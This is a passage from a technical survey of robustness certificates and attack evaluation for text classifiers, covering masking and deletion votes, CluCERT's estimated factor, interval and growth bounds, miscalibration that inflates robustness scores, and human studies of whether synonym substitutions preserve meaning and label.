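*MaskPure* (2024) gives results for RanMASK on AG News at several masking rates. With 40% of the words masked, accuracy was 96.2% and the median certificate covered one changed word. With 90% masked, accuracy was still 91.1% and the median certificate covered five. News topics can evidently still be identified under heavy masking, since a few words like "striker" or "shares" can be enough.

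The result for 90% is compatible with the strict bound, but the result for 40% is not. At 90%, a 44-word article, the average length on AG News, would keep about four words, and five changes would require a vote share above 0.89. At 40%, 60% of the words stay visible, so a single changed word appears in 60% of the copies and could reduce even a unanimous vote to 0.40. The test behind the 40% certificate must therefore be weaker than the strict one. CluCERT, discussed below, has a similar problem.

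### Training the base classifier to agree with itself

A stability term can help because vote shares count only the predicted labels and ignore the base classifier's confidence. Suppose one base classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.90 on three quarters of the masked copies and 0.30 on the rest, while another gives it 0.75 on every copy. Both average 0.75, but the first has a vote share of 0.75 and the second has a vote share of 1. In the 20-word example with four words visible, the first classifier is certified against one change and the second against two.

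Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, built a training method on this observation. They worked with images and added random Gaussian noise to the pixels, with standard deviation σ. For each image, training minimises

true-label loss on noisy copies + λ · cross-entropy between each noisy prediction and their average

In the example above, the second term is 0.74 for the inconsistent classifier and 0.56 for the consistent one. The term doesn't reach zero because it includes the entropy of the average prediction. Jeong and Shin found including this entropy useful because a plain KL divergence or squared difference often pushed predictions too close to uniform when λ was large.

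For Gaussian noise, the certificate is a distance. If the leading class has a vote share of p, no change to the image shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With a σ of 0.25, raising the vote share from 0.8 to 0.99 extends the certified distance from 0.21 to 0.58. Small gains near unanimity therefore matter a lot.

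The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with this σ. The average radius counts images that the vote gets wrong as zero.

| Training of the base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at distance 0.5 | At distance 0.75 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies with true labels | 76.6% | 42.2% | 25.1% | 0.424 |
| The same with the consistency term | 75.9% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 0.551 |
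| Stability training | 72.3% | 43.3% | 27.3% | 0.421 |

The consistency term raised certified accuracy at a distance of 0.75 by almost 22 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, with a σ of 0.5, it increased the average radius from 0.733 to 0.809 and lowered clean accuracy from 57% to 54%.

The last row of the table counts against stability-based fine-tuning. The method, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, adds the cross-entropy between clean and noisy predictions to the clean loss. Jeong and Shin tried five stability weights and reported the best, but it did not improve the average radius over training on noisy copies alone. They explain that stability training requires the network to do well on both clean and noisy images, whereas the vote never uses the prediction for the clean image. The consistency term compares noisy predictions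 only with each other.

The stability term that helps a vote differs slightly from the one most methods in earlier sections use. It should not use the clean text as the reference point, and the true-label loss should be computed on the altered copies. The evidence for this comes from images, but the reasoning about vote shares applies directly to masks and synonyms. SAFER trains its base classifier only with true labels on randomly reworded texts, so it would be a natural method to try the extra term on.

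Too large a weight λ can make a classifier give the same answer for every input, so every vote is unanimous. In a test on handwritten digits, a λ of 40 often produced a classifier that got the largest possible certificate for every image while its accuracy fell to chance.

Two noisy copies per image were enough, and the consistency term increased training time from 4.6 to 8.7 hours. Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier took 23.1 hours and, at σ = 0.5, gave a slightly smaller average radius (0.717 against 0.737).

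### Other kinds of noise for text

Moon and colleagues adapted Gaussian noise to text by adding it at several of the network's hidden layers. Their method, RSMI, also masks the words that most influence the loss. On IMDB, BERT with RSMI had 92.2% accuracy on clean text and 56.4% under TextFooler. Without masking at prediction time, its accuracy under TextFooler was 34.9%.

RSMI's theorem certifies a ball around the text's word vectors, but a word swap may move the text outside it. Suppose each swap moves one word's vector by 0.5. Four swaps move the text by 0.5 × √4, or 1.0. The standard formula for noise on the input, with a σ of 0.4 and a vote share of 0.99, gives a radius of 0.93, which covers three swaps but not four. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees an altered text will stay inside the ball, and they describe their evidence for robustness as empirical.

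Masking compares texts position by position, so inserting a single word near the beginning shifts every later word and counts as changing nearly all of them. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random instead of masking them. An inserted word then disappears from most copies, just as a replaced one does, and the certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a certain number. *CERT-ED* gave larger certified radii and higher accuracy than RanMASK on four of five datasets, and was more robust in 38 of 50 tests with actual attacks. *AdaptDel* (2025) is a later version with an adaptable deletion rate.

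Text-CRS, a method from 2024, is also designed to cover insertions and deletions, but each of its certificates allows only one type of change. *CERT-ED* calculates that converting these into certificates for mixed edits gives no guarantee for any text longer than two words. However, Bouri and Saoud list Text-CRS with 84.4% accuracy on IMDB under an actual attack, TextFooler, compared with 9.5% for SAFER.

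Researchers have since applied masking votes to other systems. *RobustMask* (2025) uses one with models that rank search results, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies a similar certificate to large language model prompts. That certificate assumes that the attacker can't alter the words that give a prompt its structure.

### CluCERT and its estimated factor

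*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to certify predictions against more word changes by making the altered copies more natural. A language model first selects the most important words in the text. The program masks a random share of these words and fills the gaps with synonyms. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote among its copies.

The tests used GPT-3.5 as the base classifier and 1,000 copies of each text. The table gives the average number of changed words that the certificates cover. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills the gaps. GSM8K is a collection of mathematical word problems.

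| Method | SST | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

All three methods used the same selection of important words. CluCERT's certificates are longer throughout, but their validity depends on a number that the method estimates.

CluCERT's theorem multiplies the masking bound by a recovery factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, it gives the strict bound from the 20-word example. A smaller γ would account for copies that contain a changed word but keep their label. However, the proof defines γ as the worst case over all pairs of texts and all masks. If the base classifier always gives the same text the same label, each case counts as 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. A single visible word swap that changes a label therefore makes γ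 equal to 1, and practically any useful classifier has such a swap.

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace γ with the vote share of the leading class. They justify this by assuming that whether a copy contains a changed word is roughly independent of whether the base classifier gets that copy right. That assumption is reasonable for words chosen at random, but an attacker picks the words that matter most.

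A made-up example shows how using γ can certify a review that is still misclassified after an attack. In the 20-word review, four words are again visible in each copy, the attacker can change two words, and the true class has a vote share of 0.80. The strict bound gives 0.80 − 0.37 = 0.43, which is too low for a certificate. With γ = 0.80, the result is 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.368 = 0.505, so the review is certified. Suppose its two most telling words are "wonderful" and "superb". The base classifier is right on every copy that contains either word, which is 36.8% of copies, and on 68.4% of the others, giving the vote share of 0.80. If replacing the two words makes the classifier wrong on all of the 36.8%, the share falls to 0.43 and the vote flips.

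With two classes, the winner's vote share can fall only through copies that originally voted for it and contain a changed word. To repair this for two changes to a 20-word text, the program could count those copies for each of the 190 pairs of words and use the highest count, with an allowance for sampling error in all 190 counts. This would give a valid bound that is often better than the strict one. The number of combinations grows quickly with more changes, but two or three changes to a short text are manageable.

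Even with a correct γ, three other steps of CluCERT would need proof:

- The theorem assumes that a copy is the same for both texts whenever the changed words are hidden. CluCERT appears to fill each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so a changed word can still influence the copy.
- The theorem bounds the vote share among all copies, while CluCERT counts votes only in the largest group. Changing a word could also change which group is largest.
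- The certificate counts changes to the selected words. One change to the original text could make the language model select several different words.

CluCERT can still be a useful defence. TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings and word swaps, had a success rate on AG News of 29.8% against CluCERT and 47.1% against RanMASK. But CluCERT's certified radii are better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

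### Interval bounds

The other way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues used and which needs no random copies. It starts from the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word's substitutes, then calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer.

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, "film" is at (0, 0), "movie" at (2, 1), "picture" at (1, 2) and "flick" at (4, 3), so the first number lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 3. Suppose a unit in the first layer calculates 0.5 times the first number minus 0.4 times the second. Over the box, its value lies between −1.2 and 2.0. For the four actual words, it is 0, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.8. The box's range is about three times as wide as the true one because the box allows combinations that no word has, such as the first number of "flick" with the second number of "film".

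The next layer takes these ranges as input and widens them in the same way. After the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible logit of the true class with the highest possible logit of each other class. If the true class's lowest logit is higher than all of these, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

Ordinary networks produce ranges too wide to certify much, so training must narrow them. It minimises the cross-entropy at the worst logits that the bounds allow. If a favourable review has a positive logit of at least 0.5 and a negative logit of at most 0.3, the worst-case loss is 0.60. Like a stability term, this loss penalises changes in the output, but it covers every allowed text at once, including those that no search would find.

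The method works for convolutional networks and LSTMs but doesn't fit BERT well. Ye and colleagues point out that the method takes whole-word vectors as input, whereas many newer models read characters or word fragments. The certified networks also lose accuracy on clean text. In the comparison by Bouri and Saoud, a convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB was 89.7% with ordinary training and 81.7% with interval-bound training, while a BiLSTM's was 89.1% and 77.6%.

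### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud replace these ranges with a growth bound matrix. Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input number j, anywhere in the input space. If the inputs move by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i moves by at most

M_i1 |δ₁| + M_i2 |δ₂| + …

Training minimises a weighted sum of the clean loss and all the entries of M. The penalty depends only on the network, so training needs no list of synonyms. One pass through the IMDB training set took 25 seconds for a BiLSTM, less than a tenth of the time needed with interval bounds.

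For the unit in the example above, the limits are 0.5 and 0.4, so swapping "film" for "flick" can change it by at most 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2. The actual change is 0.8. The growth bound is looser here than the interval calculation because it does not account for the opposite signs of the two weights.

Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a more recent design for long sequences. For an LSTM, the matrix covers a single step, in which the network reads one word and updates its memory. To certify a 200-word review, one would have to carry the bound through all 200 steps, and it can grow at each one.

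The paper reports 84.3% accuracy on IMDB under PSO, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of substitutes, but describes this result as certified robust accuracy. Its two evaluation metrics are clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Comparing the paper's bound with each text's margin could in principle yield certificates. The 84.3% doesn't come from such a comparison, so a stronger attack could lower it. The PWWS attack already lowers it to 76.8% for the BiLSTM and 76.3% for the convolutional network.

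As a training penalty, the matrix works well. The convolutional network kept 90.2% clean accuracy, slightly more than with ordinary training. Results for S4 were weaker, between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks. With BERT supplying the word vectors, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, the highest of the twelve defences compared. Several of the other defences' figures match the benchmark of Li, Xu and colleagues, which set its own restrictions on the attacker, so the defences may not all have been tested under the same rules. The derived bounds also cover only the part of the model after BERT. Changing one word to a synonym can change BERT's vectors for every word in the text, and the matrix doesn't limit how much.

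*S-GBT* adds a second penalty, on upper limits for the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes themselves change. The bound on the output gains a quadratic term:

Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

For the same matrix M, this bound can never be tighter than that of Bouri and Saoud, because it is their bound plus a nonnegative term. If the unit in the example ends in a tanh function, the quadratic term adds about 3.9 to the previous 3.2 for the swap to "flick", although the output of tanh can't change by more than 2. A second-order bound is useful when its first term contains the slope at the clean text, but here that term contains the steepest slope anywhere, so it already bounds the change without the quadratic term.

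The extra penalty might still train better networks, but the published results don't show it clearly. *S-GBT* reports 90.7% accuracy under PSO for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, and 67.3% for the older growth bound matrix method. As with its IMDB results, the 90.7% leaves out texts that the network misclassified even before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so 90.7% of those texts is about 57% of all texts. If the 67.3% counts all texts, as it seems to, the older method did better by about 10 points.

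*S-GBT* covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. It can do little for S4, whose steps are linear, or for networks with the common ReLU function, which consists of straight pieces. In both cases the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so there is nothing to penalise.

### What the guarantees cost and leave out

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
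| SAFER | Any number of swaps from its synonym table | Words outside the table, insertions, deletions | Many runs per prediction |
| Masking vote, strict bound | Any replacement of up to d words | More than d changes, insertions, deletions | Many runs per prediction |
| *CERT-ED* | Up to a set number of edits of any kind | Larger numbers of edits | Many runs per prediction |
| Interval bounds | All combinations of listed substitutes | Words outside the list, models like BERT | Slow training for LSTMs, lower clean accuracy |
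| Growth bounds | Output changes of the layers they describe | Any certified share of test texts | A small addition to training |

Voting moves most of the computation from training to use. Jeong and Shin used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. CluCERT uses only 1,000, but each needs an answer from a large language model. Wang and colleagues made their method 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise by filling the gaps from a thesaurus. This removes the computation needed to generate the copies, but not the computation needed to classify them. Interval bounds need only one calculation per text, and the ordinary prediction takes no more computation than before. All the voting certificates have a small chance of error from sampling, which more copies can reduce but not remove.

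The choice between limiting substitutions to a synonym table and limiting the number of changed words depends on the attack one expects. SAFER allows every word in a review to change, provided the attacker uses the same synonym table. Masking makes no assumption about which words the attacker uses, but in practice it covers only a handful of changes, so a 200-word review certified for five changes is still open to an attack that changes ten.

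A masking certificate can also be too broad, because it covers every possible replacement, including those that reverse the meaning. If a short review has a certificate for one change, the vote must keep its label when "wonderful" becomes "terrible". Certificates are therefore likely to be short on texts where one or two words decide the class. The averages in CluCERT's results fit that pattern, with 1.58 words for single sentences from film reviews and 3.51 for news articles. A longer certificate would make the classifier worse on some of those sentences, because it would have to keep the same label after the meaning had reversed.

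## What a high robustness score can hide

Few classifiers have a robustness certificate, so most claims of robustness are based on accuracy under attack. That accuracy can be misleadingly high if the attack misses harmful substitutions, or if the classifier keeps its answer when a substitution changes the correct answer.

### Smaller logits, same decisions

Suppose we divide all the logits in the film review example by 10. The clean review's logits go from (2.2, 0) to (0.22, 0), and its probabilities go from (0.90, 0.10) to about (0.555, 0.445). For the review with "movie" in place of "film", the probabilities go from (0.60, 0.40) to about (0.510, 0.490). The forward KL between the two versions of the review drops from 0.226 to 0.004.

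The classifier is no more robust than before. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so its decisions stay the same and every substitution that caused an error before still does. Total variation drops from 0.30 to 0.045, but the smallest shift that could change the label, which is half the margin, also drops, from 0.40 to 0.055.

Stability-based fine-tuning can reward this scaling. Dividing by 10 raises the clean loss on this review from 0.11 to 0.59, but it lowers the total loss when λ is above about 2.2. The extreme case is the constant classifier, which has the lowest total loss when λ is very large.

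Multiplying the logits by 10 also lowers the forward KL, to 0.018, because it makes both predictions nearly certain. The reverse KL stays at 0.31, and again no decision changes.

### Attacks that lose their way

If the rescaling is extreme enough, it can also interfere with attacks. TextFooler and similar attacks test changes to single words by measuring their effect on the predicted probability, so they get little guidance when the probability barely changes. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this can make a text classifier look about three times as robust as it is.

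In one experiment, DeBERTa was fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes and its logits were then divided by a constant called the temperature. A very low temperature pushed the classifier's confidence in every prediction close to 100%, while a very high one gave the classes nearly equal probabilities. Both versions were badly miscalibrated, meaning their confidence no longer matched how often they were right.

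A recalibration test can address this problem. The tester chooses the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy on clean validation texts, which normally brings the confidence back to a sensible level, and then attacks the rescaled classifier. The original classifier then labels the texts that the attack found. Both classifiers make the same decisions, so any text that fools the rescaled one also fools the original.

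| Classifier | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Logits enlarged | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Logits shrunk | 50.00007% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

For the shrunken logits, the usual recalibration failed and left accuracy at 21.9%. The 17.8% comes from a slower method that tries different temperatures and keeps the one that makes an attack most effective. Shrinking the logits had only a small effect on this dataset, but on AG News it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%, and enlarging them raised it to 84.8%.

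Rounding probably explains much of this. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's rankings of the most influential words for the ordinary classifier and the overconfident one, and found a correlation of only 0.29. With two classes and exact arithmetic, rescaling couldn't change the ranking, because a larger logit gap always means a higher probability. But neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just above one half, so an average confidence of 50.00007% is only about twelve steps above a tie. Dividing the logits by 10, as in the film review example, would hardly disturb an attack like TextFooler on a two-class task.

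Miscalibration can also arise by accident. The classifiers in the last two rows of the table became overconfident because the training program rescaled every gradient to the same length. With this rescaling, ASCC-defense, which includes a KL stability term, had 54.3% accuracy under TextFooler before recalibration and 15.1% after. Without the rescaling, its accuracy was 15.1% both before and after recalibration, so the KL term did not create false robustness by itself in this experiment. The KL term did not help against TextFooler either, although ASCC-defense did somewhat better than ordinary training under the other three attacks.

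A high temperature during training can also bring a real improvement. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 while training the network, which forced it to push the logits of different classes further apart. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at the normal temperature. Clean accuracy fell by one point, to 87.6%.

### Adversarial logit pairing

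Image researchers had already seen a defence of this general type fail. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a penalty on the difference between a network's logits for an original image and for an attacked copy. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write the full objective as the clean loss plus λ times this distance, which is the objective of stability-based fine-tuning with logits in place of probabilities. (A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes the penalty as an addition to the adversarial training loss instead.)

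"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under an attack that tried to force a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues measured 0.6% for the same defense under the same kind of attack, and 0.1% when any wrong class counted as a success for the attack.

Much of the difference came from running the attack for longer. The developers' evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps. Raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and Engstrom and colleagues ran their own attack for up to 1,000 steps. Their plots show that logit pairing sometimes made the loss around an image bumpier, so following the gradient took longer but still led to an error. The developers accepted the result but replied that their figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation is therefore conclusive only for the released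 models.

The review also describes two simpler penalties that raised the measured robustness of image models. One penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated clean images, even though the images often belong to different classes, and the other penalises large logits. Neither compares an image with a perturbed copy of itself, and both encourage small logits. This is a good reason to recalibrate the models before believing the gains, though it doesn't prove the gains were false.

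### What a fair test needs

These cases show that tests of stability-based fine-tuning should at least include recalibration, because the training loss can reward a change in the scale of the logits. An attacker who sees the logits can avoid the problem by searching for the substitution that most reduces the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other one. Temperature multiplies all these gaps by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Reusing texts that fooled another classifier is a weaker check. When Raina and colleagues tried this with TextFooler on an overconfident classifier, it kept 52.5% accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell to 18.4% with recalibration.

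A fair test also needs several attacks, each with enough time to search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared search methods under identical rules against BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. The Genetic attack's search succeeded on 95.0% of texts using about 3,200 queries per text, while TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.1% using 77. It is safest to keep adding queries or steps until accuracy stops falling.

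The attack should also target the whole defence. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, trained BERT on randomly reworded texts and then added a vote over eight random rewordings of each input. The vote cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 52.4% to 3.9%. But TextFooler had searched against BERT without the vote, and only its finished texts went through the vote. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could search against the complete system. An attack adapted to a classifier trained with a stability term would use the logit gap, search for more steps than training did and include substitutes that training left out.

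Finally, every defence has to be tested under the same rules. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the Genetic attack, but TextFooler accepted substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the Genetic attack required at least 0.75. When both attacks followed the same rules, the Genetic attack had the higher success rate.

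Small details of an attack's code can also affect the robustness score. TextFooler is supposed to keep each altered text similar to the original, but Hauser and colleagues noticed that its code compares each version with the previous one, so the text can gradually drift from the original. Comparing each version with the original instead reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. That change alone would make an ordinary classifier look more robust than many published defences.

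Repeated training runs also help show whether a gain in robustness is due to chance. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers more robust. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, saw large differences between seeds and found no significant gain. They suggest that the earlier result may have come from a single lucky run.

### Do substitutes keep the meaning?

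Even a perfectly run attack measures the right thing only if the classifier should have kept its answer. The usual argument that it should has three premises:

1. The allowed substitutes keep the meaning of the text.
2. Texts with the same meaning have the same correct label.
3. Texts with the same correct label should get the same predicted probabilities.

The definition of robustness relies on the first two. A stability term also relies on the third.

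Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler as preserving meaning. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers altered texts beside their originals and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They used 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings for each text. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one successful TextFooler attack, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". A classifier that still labelled that review favourable would be counted as robust to the change.

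Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs, so asking raters about similarity can overstate how well attacks preserve meaning.

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge one substitution at a time. For each of four attacks on BERT, the workers rated how well the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 to 7, for 100 word pairs shown alone and another 100 shown in a short passage. In context, the averages were 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. After many workers in a trial run agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, the researchers added clearer instructions and test pairs.

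From these ratings they calculated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions had an average rating above 5, which means "somewhat agree". If an attack is valid only when all its substitutions are, and the ratings are independent, an attack with two substitutions is valid about 6% of the time and one with three about 1%. The calculation depends heavily on both assumptions. It also concerns meaning, which can change without changing the label, as when "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday" in a sports report.

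Part of the problem is that words have several senses. A thesaurus lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" is a reasonable substitute in "I highly recommend it". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made in AG News articles. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of another sense. A program assigned the senses, so some of the mismatches may be its errors.

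Word vectors produced even fewer true synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in another sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. WordNet, the thesaurus they used as the standard, misses some acceptable substitutes, but the remaining neighbours were mostly unsuitable. Training methods often draw their substitution sets from the same vectors, so a stability term can train a network to ignore important differences between words.

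Attacks usually filter their texts with a sentence encoder, which turns a whole text into a vector. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the measured similarity barely more than replacing them with synonyms, so this filter can't catch a reversal of meaning. Comparing counter-fitted word vectors instead separated antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly.

Morris and colleagues made TextFooler stricter by requiring a word similarity of 0.90 and a sentence similarity of 0.98, and by adding a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack now rarely succeeded against BERT:

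| Dataset | Success with original rules | Success with strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% |

This suggests that ordinary BERT is much more robust to real synonyms than the usual attacks imply. But Hauser and colleagues point out that the strict rules also exclude substitutions that people accept. Chiang and Lee found that the rules favour different forms of the same word, which are often ungrammatical. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each text in a set of news texts, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. Still, some of the remaining failures are hard to excuse. In one negative review, changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

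### Does the label hold?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people to judge both the sentiment and the meaning of altered text. They collected short film and business reviews that nine attacks had altered to fool a classifier. Each of 378 participants labelled five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative, without seeing two versions of the same review. Participants later compared other altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved. The table shows six of the nine attacks. FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster version of the Genetic attack.

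| Reviews | Participants gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |

People often gave altered reviews their original label even when the substitutions had changed the meaning. TextFooler's rating of 2.47 is low, but participants gave its reviews the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews, and the difference was not statistically significant. Volunteers also mostly gave the Genetic attack's reviews the original label, although Morris and colleagues' crowdworkers gave them low ratings for meaning. For sentiment, then, it is roughly right to assume that substitutes from counter-fitted vectors preserve the label, but not that they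 preserve the meaning.

The label assumption often fails for substitutes from a language model. On the BAE reviews, a classifier that matched the participants' answers would score only 55.4%. A classifier with a much higher score would have to ignore changes that people noticed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most of the attacks it examined did not properly preserve the label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words, and people may miss more of the changes in longer texts. Labels in other tasks may also be more or less sensitive to wording. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

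### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier can resist synonym attacks by being less sensitive to individual words, but it may then also miss changes that reverse the meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on two tasks that compare sentences, MNLI and Quora Question Pairs (QQP). In QQP, the model predicts whether two questions are duplicates. Their synonym attack could replace any number of words. Their antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model's prediction didn't change. For example, they replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of two duplicate questions, and BERT still classified the pair as duplicates with 97.6% confidence.

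The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, so lower is better. The SAFER results use only its training on random synonym swaps, without the vote.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

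SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made BERT more likely to miss an antonym, by about 6 points on MNLI and 5 on QQP. For RoBERTa on MNLI, the increase was 11 points. BERT's clean accuracy stayed within half a point of ordinary training on both tasks, so it didn't reveal the problem. Tests that added or removed a negation, such as changing "can" to "can't", showed a similar trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

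Robust training doesn't always have this effect. A2T lowered the success of synonym attacks on BERT without making antonym attacks more successful, although it protected less well than SAFER. The ordinary model missed more than half of the antonyms on MNLI, so robust training worsened an existing weakness. Some of these apparent mistakes are correct predictions, because an antonym in an unimportant part of a sentence can leave the correct label unchanged.

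Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of distance. Suppose the vector for "good" is 5 away from its furthest synonym but only 3 away from "bad". A network that gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of 5 will then treat "bad" like "good". A convex hull of the synonyms can avoid this if "bad" lies outside it. The substitution sets may also have contributed, because they came from GloVe vectors. If these were not counter-fitted, the sets probably contained some antonyms, and SAFER would have trained the network directly to ignore the difference between a word and its antonym.

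Their remedy is to use antonyms in training as well. Let d₊ be the distance between the network's features for a text and for a copy with synonyms, and d₋ the distance to a copy with antonyms. The best version of the method adds this term to the clean loss, multiplied by a weight:

max(0, 1 + d₊ − d₋)

If d₊ is 0.1 and d₋ is 0.2, the term is 0.9. Training lowers it by moving the synonym copy closer and the antonym copy further away.

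On MNLI, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 57.5% to 34.3%, but synonym attacks still succeeded 25.7% of the time, more than twice as often as with SAFER. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same thesaurus, so part of the improvement on antonyms may be specific to this test. The experiment doesn't show that the network learned to detect other reversals of meaning.

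None of these methods penalises divergence between predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how a KL stability term would behave. The risk depends on what the substitution sets contain. A stability term could use the same remedy by rewarding different predictions when an antonym changes the correct label.

### When a weaker word keeps the label

The third premise can fail even when the first two roughly hold. Replacing "superb" with "decent" in a film review leaves it favourable, but less so. If the classifier's probability for the positive label is supposed to reflect how likely a reader is to call the review positive, it should go down a little.

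Suppose 90% of readers would call a review positive when it contains "superb", and 75% would when "decent" replaces that word. A classifier that predicts exactly these shares has a forward KL of 0.07 between its predictions for the two versions, so the stability term penalises it even though both predictions are accurate.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose both versions are equally common in the training data, each has the other as its perturbed version, and the network can set their two predictions independently. If training holds the clean prediction constant in the forward KL, the difference between the two predictions shrinks from 0.15 to

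0.15 / (1 + 2λ)

When λ is 1, the predictions are 0.85 and 0.80 instead of 0.90 and 0.75. When λ is 5, they are about 0.83 and 0.82, and the difference between "superb" and "decent" has almost disappeared. A real network can't set every prediction independently, and a text usually has many possible substitutes, so the formula only illustrates the direction of the effect.

The lost difference matters if people use the classifier to rank reviews by probability or to send uncertain cases to a person. It does no harm here if they only need to know whether a review is positive, but in a mixed review near the boundary between positive and negative, the weaker word might change the label most readers would choose.

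A better list of synonyms would help, since "decent" is a poor substitute for "superb". Another option is to penalise only shifts in total variation larger than half the margin, because smaller ones can't change the label. For the review with "superb", that limit is 0.40, so the shift of 0.15 would not be penalised. The limit would have to apply to all the substitutions in a text together. If weaker words replace every strong word of praise in a long review, the correct label may change.

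## Large language models used as classifiers

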